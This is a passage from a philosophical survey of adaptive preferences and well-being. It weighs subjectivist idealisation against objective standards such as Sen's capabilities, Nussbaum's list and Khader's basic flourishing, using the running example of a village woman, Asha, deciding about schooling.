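Sobel's answer to Enoch is that experience makes a person's attitudes respond to each option as it really is. Pineapple has a certain taste whatever anyone thinks of it, so there is an independent truth to track, but it isn't a truth about what is good for anyone. Sobel thinks people have the same point in mind when they say they didn't "really" want what they got.

He also doubts that idealisers choose their conditions to reach a verdict they already favour. Their critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want. A philosopher who wanted to rig the verdict would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to discover.

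Sobel's reply gives subjectivists a reason to correct mistakes, but it supports less idealisation than some of them use. Knowing what study is like doesn't require unlimited powers of thought, and the need for accuracy doesn't explain why a person's desires should be coherent. Sobel mentions another reason, that informed desires are more rational because reason has influenced them as far as it can. But he sets it aside because it seems to him further from what subjectivists have usually had in mind.

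Having a reason to discount a desire also isn't enough to justify putting another in its place. We can discount a man's refusal of pineapple if he thinks it tastes of soap, but we need a further reason to rely on the desire he would have after tasting it. Here there is one, because a mouthful would barely change him and his liking it would reveal something about the palate he already has. Ten years of study would change Asha much more. If she came to love it, we couldn't tell from an accurate picture of study whether her love revealed something about her as she is now or was created by those years.

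A referee for Sobel's article suggested that the taster in his ice-cream test already wants a flavour she will enjoy, and only learns from the test which one that is. Donald Hubin develops a theory along these lines, which counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake and uses information to find out how she can get it. Sobel concedes that such a theory may give results as plausible as those of idealised theories. So the ice-cream test alone doesn't show that subjectivists need to look beyond actual desires.

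Enoch and Sobel also disagree about the fit requirement. Enoch thinks that if a person's good must engage her, it must engage her as she actually is, which favours her actual desires. Sobel replies that nobody finds it alienating to ask a local resident which restaurants are good, although the answer may give the person asking new desires. People can also be alienated from their actual desires, as a reluctant addict is, so counting all of them is a poor way to ensure that a person's good isn't alien to her.

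Enoch's challenge has much less force against Dorsey, who uses idealisation to find out what a person values now. There is a fact about what she values, and she may misreport it when first asked, just as a watch may show the wrong time. Dorsey can therefore improve the conditions in which she answers for the same reason that Enoch would charge the watch's battery, which is to get an accurate answer. He needn't suppose that anything is good independently of her values, and he can even maintain his claim that the heart of subjectivism requires idealisation.

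But this use of idealisation makes Dorsey's theory closer to Heathwood's than it first appears. If better conditions only reveal what Asha already values, they can correct misunderstandings and slips but can't replace a value she really has. The second Asha may value her life at home just as she says she does. If deprivation has shaped even her deepest values, an accurate report of them will include its effects.

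### Stating the fit requirement

Enoch and Sobel both rely on the fit requirement, but Königs (2022), in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?*, argues that no statement of it meets all three conditions needed to support subjectivism. The statement must be explicit, so it can't rest on metaphors such as "resonate" and "alien". It must be distinct from subjectivism, since otherwise subjectivists would be assuming what they are trying to support. And it must be exclusive to subjectivism, because a requirement that objectivists can also meet gives no reason to reject objectivism.

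It is hard to state a resonance constraint that favours subjectivism without restating it. "Nothing is good for a person unless she has, or would have, a favourable attitude to it" is clear, but it is very nearly subjectivism itself. "A person's good must suit her nature" is different from subjectivism, but an objectivist who thinks that people flourish by developing their own capacities can accept it. "A person's good must not leave her cold" is more promising. But an objectivist could agree that a person benefits from opera only if she enjoys it, and still insist that enjoying opera is better for her than enjoying something trivial, whatever she thinks. Andrew Alwood likewise argues that sophisticated objectivists can accept a resonance constraint and even use it against their opponents. He adds that every theory of well-being must allow that people can be alienated from their own good.

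A subjectivist might reply that Königs asks too much. Our most basic convictions are often hard to state without using the theory they support, and Railton's example of the man unmoved by opera may be persuasive without a general principle behind it. This reply is fair, but the example doesn't show how to treat attitudes the man doesn't have yet. If he might come to love opera after ten years of lessons, some will say that opera suits him, and others that the lessons would turn him into someone it suits. Without a clearer account of fit, we can't use the example to decide whether to count Asha's actual attitudes or her idealised ones.

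### Choosing the conditions

Anyone who idealises also has to choose the conditions. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what could justify the choice. He is writing about what a person has reason to value, which is broader than her own good, but the problem is the same. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead her to want different things. If idealisation is meant to determine what has value for her, we can't choose a procedure by checking which one gives the right answer, because there is no right answer until we have chosen a procedure.

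Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling candidate, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of flickering patterns of light among tiny machines. This being can't explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith, except by saying they are a bit like happiness. Faced with a choice between this world and one of happy puppies, Carlsmith isn't sure he should trust his improved self.

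A person might also end up with quite different values depending on the order in which she learns things, such as which of two books she reads first. And information alone doesn't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Some philosophers add that the idealised person should be calm, empathetic or vividly imaginative. Carlsmith objects that these additions themselves express values. Someone who prefers the judgments she makes when calm to those she makes when passionate is already favouring some of her attitudes over others.

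We might instead let each person choose the conditions that she trusts. This fits subjectivism better, but people are often unsure what to trust, and a preference about procedures can be adaptive too. The first Asha might trust what she would think after a few years at school. The second might say that books give people strange ideas, and that she would rather sit for a month with the oldest women in the village. If her own choice decides which conditions count, the test will probably confirm what she already thinks. She also could not be wrong about the test, although people do sometimes come to distrust a way of thinking because of the conclusions it leads them to.

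Letting her idealised self choose doesn't help either, because we would first need a procedure to produce that self. We could require only that she endorse the procedure after going through it, but brainwashing could meet that requirement, since someone thoroughly converted by a cult may well describe her conversion as the moment she first saw clearly.

The problem is less serious if different procedures mostly give similar results. Carlsmith allows that they might, and that some disagreement would be tolerable, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald. Most sensible procedures would probably lead the first Asha to want at least a little study for herself, given how much she admires it in others. We have less reason to expect similar results for the second Asha, because her present attitudes support study so little that the result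 depends almost entirely on what the procedure adds.

Carlsmith settles on the modest view that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give the opinions of their hypothetical selves. Asha could treat an educated version of herself like an aunt who moved to the city, whose advice she would listen to but might not take. She could still change her mind, but nobody would have grounds to say that her preference wasn't a genuine value merely because the educated Asha didn't share it.

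## Judging preferences by an objective standard

For an objectivist, study could be good or bad for Asha whatever she or her educated counterpart thinks of it. This view makes some adapted preferences easy to criticise. A woman who has stopped wanting more food may still be undernourished, and that is bad for her even if it no longer troubles her.

Some philosophers hold that we can't tell which adaptive preferences are troubling without an account of what is good for people. On their view, a short boy who gives up on basketball differs from a girl who gives up on school because he can have a good life without the game, whereas a girl who never learns to read misses something important.

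### Sen on muted deprivation

Amartya Sen reached this view by looking at how families divide food, medicine and work. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he responds to writers who doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied in some traditional societies. They had observed that a rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare.

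Sen accepts the observation but rejects the conclusion. How women see their own interests varies within these societies, and it can change quickly when they take paid work or enter politics. Unequal arrangements often last because the people at the bottom accept them as legitimate, so a lack of protest is poor evidence of equality. Some things, such as illness and hunger, are bad for a person before she has formed any view about them.

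Sen accepts that someone with little prospect of improvement has good reason to enjoy small mercies and to want only what she can get, because this saves her from constant disappointment. But any measure based on happiness or satisfied desire will then understate her deprivation. He therefore prefers to assess well-being by a person's *functionings*, which are the things she manages to do or be, and her *capabilities*, which are the functionings she is able to achieve. Functionings include being well nourished, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame.

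Sen also thinks adapted perceptions can help to cause the deprivation they conceal. In John Nash's model of bargaining, two people both gain by cooperating, and they settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains. Sen objects that the model assumes people see their own interests clearly. He argues that a woman who values her own well-being less will tend to get less from the bargain.

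Suppose, for example, that a husband and wife have ten units of food to divide, and will get nothing if they can't agree. If each cares only about their own share, Nash's solution, which maximises the product of their benefits, gives them five units each. Now suppose the wife has learned to count a quarter of what her husband eats as a benefit to herself. If she gets *x* units, she sees her benefit as *x* + (10 − *x*)/4, while he still sees his as 10 − *x*. The product of these is largest when *x* is 3⅓, so she now gets a third less food. Yet she sees her benefit as 3⅓ + 1⅔, or five, the same as before, so asking her how she was doing would not reveal the loss of food.

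A subjectivist may ask why a hungry wife's pleasure in seeing her husband well fed shouldn't count towards her well-being. Sen replies by distinguishing a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals for other people. Feeding her husband may achieve one of her goals and still leave her hungry. This seems right, but a subjectivist can accept it too. Heathwood, himself a subjectivist, also thinks people can sacrifice their own well-being in doing what they most want, and he explains this by the kind of desire involved.

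Some of Sen's evidence comes from studies of working women. Maria Mies found that lace makers in Narsapur, whose products went to the world market, regarded their work as a spare-time activity and so couldn't bargain for a fair wage. Zarina Bhatty found that most women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad had more money to spend and more say in spending it, and most said that their families treated them better because they earned. This last finding relies on the women's own reports. Sen's argument gives us a reason to be careful with such reports, especially reports of contentment, but he clearly needs them as evidence.

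### The widows of Singur

In a 1944 health survey at Singur that Sen cites, nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5 per cent of the widows rated their health poorly. Sen took the gap as a sign of how far people's perceptions can differ from their actual conditions.

Lal and Seal (1949) wrote *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* for the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health. As the title indicates, it was a general survey of rural health, not an experiment on adaptation, so the comparison needs some care.

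The percentages alone don't show how many people were surveyed. One widow in forty and twenty-five in a thousand are both 2.5 per cent, but the second result would be much more reliable. They also don't show whether the widows and widowers were of similar age. Where men marry younger women and widows seldom remarry, many widows may be younger than the typical widower, and healthier for that reason. A widow who depended on her in-laws might also have thought it unwise to complain, particularly if they were listening. To show that the widows had misjudged their health, we would need an independent measure, such as a medical examination of the same people.

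Sen himself shows how easily a survey from these years could mislead. After the famine, a researcher asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and the answers suggested that many more men had died than women. But relief workers were readier to feed women than able-bodied men, so the researcher probably asked too many women. A woman typically has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, because she has a husband, so she is more likely to have lost a male relative than a female one. More complete records suggested that the famine killed men and women in roughly the usual proportions.

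Evidence of deprivation that doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions is easier to find for Indian women in general than for Singur's widows. In 1981 India had about 935 women for every 1,000 men, down from 972 in 1901. Sen calculates that if the ratio had matched Africa's, about 30 million more women would have been alive in India when he wrote. Even if women get used to poor health care, the deaths it causes still show up in population figures. These figures support Sen's claim that women were going without, though they don't show how the Singur widows felt about it.

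Widows gave less cheerful answers in India's National Sample Survey of 2004, where reported illness was 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers. The two surveys are sixty years apart and aren't strictly comparable, but such a reversal would fit Sen's view that people's perceptions of their own condition can change.

### Nussbaum's list

Sen says that capabilities need evaluating, since they are diverse and have no common unit. Nussbaum evaluates them by drawing up a list. In *Women and Human Development* she names ten central capabilities:

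- life of a normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from violence
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
- affiliation with others, on terms of self-respect
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She proposes a threshold for each of these, below which a society should let nobody fall. In her view, plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another, so a generous food ration can't compensate someone for being unable to leave a violent husband.

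Nussbaum can use the list to separate cases that Elster's definition treats alike. Nobody falls below a threshold by giving up on professional basketball or a career in opera. Someone who learns to live without enough food, or without any claim to equal treatment at work, as Jayamma did, has adapted to lacking something on the list. Her contentment is therefore no reason for the government to leave things as they are.

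Nussbaum generally wants governments to secure capabilities and to leave people free not to use them. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally thin, but only the first could have eaten. This focus on what people are able to do makes her list of capabilities less intrusive than it looks, but it also limits what the list can show about a person's own good. A woman who gains the right to stand for office and never thinks of using it has one more capability, but it isn't obvious that her life has gone any better. Nussbaum wrote the list to guide constitutions, so anyone who uses it as a theory of what is good for each person has to add an argument that lacking a capability, or failing to use it, makes that person's life worse.

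### Khader on basic flourishing

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on feminism and international development, builds an objective standard into the definition of adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she reserves the term for a preference that is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, that was formed under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that we expect to change if the person has better conditions and a chance to think it over.

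Each condition excludes some preferences. A woman who grew up poor may have come to love singing in bad circumstances, but it does her no harm. A rich man who ruins his health with drink harms himself, but not because he lacked what he needed for a decent life. A nun who eats one small meal a day may have grown up hungry and may be damaging her health, but if she would still eat this way with plenty of food available, her preference doesn't meet the third condition.

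Khader supports the third condition by claiming that people tend to seek their own basic flourishing. So if someone in harsh circumstances seems to be working against her own, the circumstances are a likely explanation. By "basic" Khader means a modest level of things like health, safety and education. She wants people from different cultures to work out the details together, and expects the result to be fairly vague. That vagueness would leave hard cases unsettled, but people using a more detailed standard would be more likely to mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a bad one.

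Khader's definition doesn't treat adaptation as a failure of autonomy. A woman may think it right that her brothers eat first and still be a hard bargainer at the market, a leader in her temple and shrewd with money. Calling that first preference adaptive is a judgement about the preference and the conditions behind it, not about her ability to run her life. Khader also stresses that people in bad conditions often trade one part of their flourishing for another. If eating less keeps a woman safe in her marriage, she may value food as much as anyone does. An outsider who noticed only her small portions would misdescribe her, and Baber thinks something similar has happened to the women in Nussbaum's examples.

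When a development worker suspects that a woman's preference is adaptive in this sense, Khader thinks the worker should begin by talking with her. The woman usually knows what the preference protects her from and what she would lose by changing it. The worker may also be wrong to expect that the preference would change under better conditions. If conditions improve and the woman still wants the same thing after having time to reflect, the worker should stop calling her preference adaptive.

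This resembles Brandt's test, which counts a desire as rational if it is too deeply rooted to change. But Khader's account doesn't imply that a preference is good for someone because it survives. An objectivist can say that the nun's preference isn't adaptive in Khader's sense but that her diet is still bad for her.

### Choices, beliefs, desires and values

The loose use of "preference" obscures whether a lack of alternatives has shaped a person's choices, beliefs, desires or values. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

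| What has adapted | Example | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| A choice | A woman stays with a violent husband because she has nowhere else to live. | Somewhere else to live |
| A belief | A worker thinks that every employer pays women less. | Evidence that some don't |
| A desire | Someone who has never had enough to eat is no longer hungry for more. | Regular meals, perhaps over some time |
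| A value | A widow thinks that eating little is how a good widow honours her husband. | A change in what she thinks a good life is |

In the first case there may be nothing wrong with the woman's attitudes, and a counsellor who tried to raise her aspirations would be wasting her time. Correcting a belief is usually harmless, provided the new belief is true. Values are harder to correct without harm, because people organise their lives around them. The widow's restraint may connect her to her dead husband, give her a respected place among her neighbours, and give her a reason to think that twenty years of hunger were worth enduring.

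Some values are also what psychologists such as Philip Tetlock call sacred. Their holders refuse to weigh them against ordinary goods and find the suggestion offensive. If a nurse offered the widow a better diet in exchange for giving up her fast, the widow might see it as an attempt to buy her loyalty.

Suppose the nurse nevertheless persuades the widow that the fast was pointless. She eats better and her health improves. She may also come to believe that she went hungry for twenty years for nothing, lose the company of women who still fast, and find no other way to remember her husband that means as much. In that case, changing her values has harmed her. An objectivist should readily admit this, since affiliation, emotional attachment and planning one's own life are all on Nussbaum's list.

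According to this argument, the widow could lose a lot if her value were changed, even if she would have been better off never acquiring it. The argument is strongest against attempts to change older people, who have built more of their lives on what they value and have less time to build anything else. It also gives a reason to look for improvements that leave the value alone. If the rules of the fast allow milk and lentils, for example, the nurse could make sure that the widow gets plenty of both.

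### Two objections

Judging by an objective standard that someone is badly off doesn't give anyone authority over her. This answers the charge of paternalism, which rests on the idea that experts who know what is good for people are entitled to impose it. Nussbaum's emphasis on capabilities further protects against paternalism. For example, opening an evening school gives women a choice they lacked without requiring them to attend.

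A subtler form of the charge is that the idea of adaptation can let a list's defenders dismiss the testimony of the people best placed to correct it. Suppose a list wrongly implies that some group of people live badly. When they say their lives are fine, the list's defenders reply that they have adapted, and cite their contentment with a bad life as proof. Elizabeth Barnes raises this worry about disabled people. Others can dismiss their reports of living well only by assuming from the start that disability makes life worse.

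Objectivists can avoid the circle if they have evidence against the preference besides its conflict with the list. Khader's third condition supplies some, because it predicts what people will do when their circumstances improve. If wheelchair users with good housing, work and transport still don't regard their lives as second-rate, that counts against the theory that they were only making the best of things. But some objectivists might not revise the list in response. Those who think that people's attitudes have no bearing on their good could still say that the contented are mistaken, in which case the worry remains.

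The fit requirement leads to a different objection. If study bores Asha and always would, a theory on which it benefits her seems to describe what is good for someone else. Objectivists can again accept a version of the requirement, on which a good life for her must be one she would enjoy or one that suits her capacities. They can add that her present boredom is weak evidence about either, because she has so little experience of study.

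Sen's examples of illness and undernourishment also make the requirement look less compelling than Railton's opera does, because we can tell that pneumonia is bad for someone without asking whether it suits her. But subjectivists can explain these cases too, since nearly everyone dislikes being in pain or too weak to work, however low their expectations. Objectivism is more distinctive where deprivation causes no such misery, as when people lack literacy or a say in public affairs. But these are also the goods that sensible people disagree about most, and the ones people are most likely to say they are no worse off without.

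### Asha's schooling and her position

An objectivist who counts learning as a basic good would say that both Ashas have missed something. Nussbaum's threshold includes an adequate education, and a village where girls leave school at twelve probably doesn't provide one. This verdict doesn't depend on whether Asha respects the teacher, as the first Asha does and the second doesn't. That is the main attraction of objectivism here, because every test based on the second Asha's attitudes risked endorsing the attitudes her upbringing had produced.

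It doesn't follow that their preference for household work is bad for them. Running a household can be part of a flourishing life, and so can preferring it to study. Khader's first condition requires us to look at the circumstances that come with the preference. If Asha has savings, good health and a say in family decisions, her preference may be consistent with basic flourishing. If she has no money of her own and no way to earn any, Sen's account of bargaining gives a reason for concern even if she loves housework, because the worse she would fare if the marriage broke down, the worse the terms she can expect within it.

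The two Ashas differ more in what a friend could reasonably expect and suggest. The first already admires learning and is held back largely by a belief about grown women and classrooms, which a visit to an evening school might change. Her preference plausibly meets Khader's third condition. The second values the household life itself and wants it for her daughter. Nobody can be confident that schooling would change her mind, and if a teacher did convince her that she had wasted her life, that might do her more harm than good. Her daughter is ten and has not yet built a life on those values, so an objectivist can argue that the girl should stay at school without asking her mother to give up any of her own values.

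## Whether full experience would undo adaptation

A subjectivist can say that Asha has missed something only if, under suitable conditions, she herself would want to study. For the second Asha, whose attitudes all agree, full experience seems the condition most likely to make a difference, because study is what she knows least about. But some philosophers doubt that anyone, even an imaginary person, could have full experience of several very different lives. And if someone could, her preferences might still depend on which of those lives had shaped them.

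### Three ways to get to know a life

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) attacked the most ambitious version of idealisation, though he defended idealisation in 2009. The 1994 paper considers several models of how the idealised person could learn what all her possible lives are like.

On the simplest model, she learns about lives from reports. Sobel thinks reports are not enough, because some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has lived them.

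On a serial model, she would live the lives one after another, remembering each as she goes, but the memories would change the later lives. Asha's experience of life at home depends partly on her never having known any other. If she came to it after ten years of study, she would keep comparing the two, and she would learn what it is like to *return* to a household. Some experiences can't be had twice at all. A woman who has lived through her father's death in four lives will not be shocked by it in the fifth.

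Sobel's third model adds amnesia to deal with this. The idealised person forgets each life before she starts the next, so she comes to each one fresh, and she gets all her memories back at the end. crazy88 and a co-author explain in a post on the forum LessWrong that Sobel has two worries about this final step. Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the idealised person's own outlook may stop her from appreciating what mattered to the women who lived those lives. The process might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through this may be too unlike Asha to speak for her.

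Two of Sobel's objections don't depend on the model. One is that a person could be idealised at different stages of life. Asha at twenty, forty and seventy might give different advice after the same experience, and it isn't obvious whose advice counts. The other is that someone who has known near-perfect lives might look at the actual person as we might look at ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. That conclusion would reflect the contrast between the lives more than anything wrong with the actual one. A milder version of this bias could easily affect Asha's idealised counterpart, who might think an evening class hardly worth attending after thirty years among great scholars.

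### Why each life seems to need its own judge

Connie Rosati raised a related objection a few months later in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person would understand all her possible lives and also take in the point of view she would have while living each of them. Rosati doubts that there is any such point of view.

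In a review for the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, Kurt Norlin explains why comparing lives is harder than comparing ice creams. Nobody has to acquire new tastes to find out what liquorice ice cream is like. But suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate the first fully she would need to be sensitive, and to appreciate the second she would need not to be. An adviser who could manage both would be so changeable that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, takes this to be the core of Sobel and Rosati's objection. The idealised person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once, and taking up one excludes the others.

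Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how a series of reasonable steps leads defenders of idealisation to requirements that may seem excessive. Facts alone may not move someone, so the idealised person should also have experience, and some tastes take training. A shy man might love being a stand-up comedian if he got over his shyness, so it seems that the idealised person should have a different character too.

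It is unclear, though, which character the idealised person should have. Noggle remarks that if he became more spiritual he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly he might want to leave philosophy for an MBA. We can't call one set of traits ideal because of the life it leads to unless we already know which life is better. The neutral alternative is to consult every personality he could develop, which is how the ideal observer comes to differ so much from the man whose good is in question. Similarly, Asha might get most out of study if she were someone who didn't notice an untidy kitchen, and most out of running a house if she were someone who couldn't read until the kitchen was clean. Noggle's solution is to tie a person's good to the central concerns that make her who she is. This keeps her good close to her, but the second Asha's central concerns are the ones her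 upbringing gave her.

Even a coherent adviser might lack authority. Rosati argues that a person could hear what her fully informed self wants for her and answer that this isn't really *her*. In Shemmer's example, a man's informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but don't require, and wants the actual man to convert too. The actual man sees no reason to and may reasonably decline. Shemmer therefore thinks the informed self's advice should at least be justifiable, in principle, to someone the actual person has reason to trust.

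Rosati also complains that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, which makes it hard to ask what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals for herself belong among her motives. This reply works well for the first Asha, because her educated counterpart would speak for the learning she already admires. The second Asha has no such ideal. If she is told that an educated version of herself loves books, she may feel about as much kinship with that woman as with the schoolteacher.

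### The same facts told differently

Velleman's objection to Brandt's theory is that there is no single way of knowing all the facts. A person's mind would have to change before she could know everything. Many different changes would make this possible, and each might leave her wanting something different. The facts can also be represented in many ways, and her reaction to a fact depends on how she represents it.

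The same year of study could be accurately described as a thousand hours at a desk, as forty books, or as the evening when a woman reads her sister's letter aloud without help. These descriptions probably wouldn't move Asha equally. Brandt's demand that she picture the facts vividly doesn't help to choose between them, because any vivid picture shows particular things from a particular point of view. If she were given every description in turn, someone would still have to decide their order and how long she should spend on each.

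Living the year doesn't avoid these problems, even though she no longer relies on anyone's description. She can't relive a thousand hours whenever she compares study with housework, so she has to remember the year somehow, and the choice between the desk and the letter arises again.

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) starts with cases where learning more clearly seems to improve a person's desires. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison. Loeb's own wish to leave philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he found out that lifeguards earned even less. He is much less confident that desires would keep improving all the way to full information. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the writer Gwern, lists Loeb's main doubts. Learning enough could take several lifetimes, and the verdict on what is good for a person might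 keep changing as she learned more. We could count only what the science of her day can tell her, but then what is good for her would depend on the century she is born in.

Defenders can say that an idealised mind would learn faster. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb answers that such a mind would break the laws of human psychology. Gwern is unpersuaded, because those laws describe only one of the many arrangements that physics allows. This is a fair reply to the claim that such a being is impossible, but it does little to show that we know what the being would want. If we may alter Asha's psychology however we like, we still face Velleman's question about which alteration to choose.

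### Asking for less

Most of these objections assume that the idealised person must know everything and never make mistakes. Gwern suggests dropping both requirements, since people compare experiences well enough without meeting them. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove her adviser impossible, but only finds that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He adds that a theory could require all the information a person is *capable* of having. Murphy, who rejects idealisation altogether, also allows that a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Sobel has softened his own position in a postscript to his 1994 article, reprinted in *From Valuing to Value* (2016), where he doubts that subjectivists ever needed to fit so much experience into one mind.

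There are more specific replies too:

- Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 dissertation that someone can assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. He doubts that knowing what something is like tells us much about its value.
- One defender, whose proposal Gwern summarises, has the judge compare lives two at a time and ask only which is more satisfying. If the satisfaction is part of each life, different judges who relive the same lives should mostly agree.
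- Crazy88 and the co-author imagine a parliament of selves, in which versions of a person who have developed along different paths vote and bargain. Nobody has to live more than one life. They offer it as a way to find out what someone values, and don't claim that it defines her good.
- A commenter on Gwern's post proposes that where well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, neither life is better for her than the other.

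Tupa's reply seems least convincing for deprived people, because descriptions convey least to them. Comparing lives by satisfaction makes the judge's task easier, but the life of a woman who has learned to be satisfied with very little will score well. The parliament's inventors admit that it has a different weakness, which is that someone has to decide who sits in it.

Still, the modest condition is enough for most real purposes. We don't need to know how Asha would rank ten thousand lives, only how she would compare housework, study and perhaps some mixture of the two. Some women have lived all three and can still describe them clearly. So we can reasonably suppose that Asha could know both lives well, if imperfectly, and we will assume that she does.

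### Desires that survive the facts

Anita Superson thinks full experience may not undo adaptation. In "Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests" (2005), she discusses desires that people form under oppression and that help sustain it, such as a wife's desire to be servile. She argues that the usual tests of informed desire, which require full information and a mind free of conditions like psychosis, don't exclude these desires. A servile wife can meet both requirements. She may know exactly how other women live and what she loses by deferring to her husband, and think the loss is right because he matters more than she does.

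Superson can accept that information sometimes helps. Some women defer because they have heard that all marriages are like theirs, and they would stop if they saw others. But Superson's point is about what remains once false beliefs are corrected. The thought that one matters less than other people is harder to dislodge, because it affects how a person takes in everything else. A woman who thinks this way might spend a year in a marriage between equals and feel only that she was taking more than her share.

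To remedy this, Superson adds a condition inspired by Kant, that the idealised person must also appreciate that she has the same worth as anyone else. Superson argues that a person who appreciates this would find it irrational to adopt a servile desire. The condition would probably exclude the desires that worry Superson, but it also puts a value into the test that the woman herself may not hold, which subjectivists had hoped to avoid. They could reply that a belief in one's own equal worth is true, and so belongs with the rest of the information, but that reply depends on there being moral facts for her to learn.

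The second Asha's preference need not be servile, since she may think she is as good as anyone and still find books dull. The more serious difficulty in her case is that knowing a life well usually involves changing in response to it.

### Which life comes last

Suppose Asha rates life at home and a life of study out of ten. She knows both lives thoroughly, so no mistakes about either affect her ratings. But her ratings depend on where she formed the preferences she judges by.

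| | Life at home | Life of study |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by preferences formed at home | 8 | 5 |
| Judged by preferences formed in study | 3 | 9 |

In the serial model, suppose that each life leaves Asha with the preferences it forms. If she lives at home first and then studies, she ends up preferring study by six points. If she studies first and then lives at home, she ends up preferring home by three. She has the same two experiences in both cases, but she prefers whichever life she lived last.

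A preference that rests on ignorance alone is different, because full experience removes the fault whatever order the experiences come in. Suppose a woman's tastes stay the same throughout, and she would rate home 6 and study 7 if she knew both. She now rates study only 2 because she thinks teachers still beat their pupils. A few weeks in a classroom would correct that belief. Whether she went before or after her years at home, she would rate study 7 once she had experienced both.

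Sobel's ice-cream testers vary the order of the flavours, which makes sense when a taster has a steady preference and the order adds a little noise to it. This can't repair the test for Asha. If we vary the order of her lives, half the trials will favour home and half will favour study, and there may be no steady preference for the average to reveal.

Amnesia doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose Asha gets her memories back. If she judges by the preferences she had before the exercise began, which she formed at home, she rates home above study by 8 to 5, and her upbringing still influences the result. If she judges by the preferences she had while studying, she rates study higher. The returning memories might instead give her wholly new preferences, but it would take a further argument to show that these had more authority than the others.

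Escaping the village may have made some of the studying Asha's ratings sounder, but ten years at a college also close off another kind of life. She may have no children and no house of her own, and may have learned to look down on women who talk about recipes. If that is why she gives home a 3, her low opinion of housework is partly sour grapes, even though she formed it later.

The example works only if each life changes Asha's standards. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), distinguish changes that come from learning something about what one already wants from fundamental changes, which alter what one wants for its own sake. The first Asha's change would probably be mostly of the first kind, because she already admires learning and lacks only the knowledge that it could be for her. Her two rows might therefore not differ much. If she rated study higher in both, the order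 wouldn't matter and full experience would settle the question. The second Asha's change looks more like the fundamental kind. It may be very hard to tell the two kinds apart in practice, because someone whose standards have shifted will naturally describe the shift as finally seeing what she had been missing.

Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows that if he marries he will prefer to be single, and that if he stays single he will prefer to be married. Asha, by contrast, would be glad of whichever life she led. If we judge a life by the preferences it produces, any choice Asha makes will seem right, while Bykvist's man will always seem to have chosen wrongly. Trying the options gives neither of them a stable standard for comparing them, because their preferences change with the life they lead.

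### Choosing on behalf of someone else one might become

L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, is a small example. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or sense of who they are. Becoming a parent is often both. Paul also gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that it is wonderful and that no human could understand, but they are judging as vampires, so it is unclear how much weight someone who is still human should give their enthusiasm.

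The full-experience condition deals very well with the epistemic part of the problem, because an idealised person who has tasted durian no longer has to guess what it tastes like. It deals less well with the personal part, and in a sense creates that part, because the idealised person has been through every transformation on offer. Her judgement that a change was good may itself be a result of the change, somewhat as a vampire's approval of being a vampire may result from having become one.

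Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This is sensible advice for the person choosing. But the desire for discovery is itself a preference, and a village that keeps girls at home may not encourage it. The second Asha could decline the offer because she doesn't want to discover these things.

Richard Pettigrew takes up the same problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person should consider her past and future values as well as her present ones. Roughly, she scores each possible future by averaging the values that her past, present and future selves in that future would assign to it, and she can give some selves more weight than others.

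We can try this with Asha's ratings. If she stays at home, all her selves have preferences formed at home, so staying scores 8. If she studies, her past and present selves still rate study at 5, while her later self rates it at 9. Let *p* be the share of the weight that goes to her past and present selves. Studying then scores 5*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 4*p*. This is more than 8 only if *p* is below a quarter, so Asha should study only if her later self gets more than three-quarters of the weight.

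The result would be different if both selves had to judge both lives, as they might in a parliament. Home would then score 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 + 5*p*, and study would win whenever *p* was below two-thirds. With equal weights, study beats home by 7 to 5.5. Pettigrew's method leaves out what the studying Asha thinks of home, because she never exists if Asha stays at home. That seems right for deciding what to do, but someone who suspects that the actual Asha's contentment is adaptive may feel that the method excludes the most important opinion.

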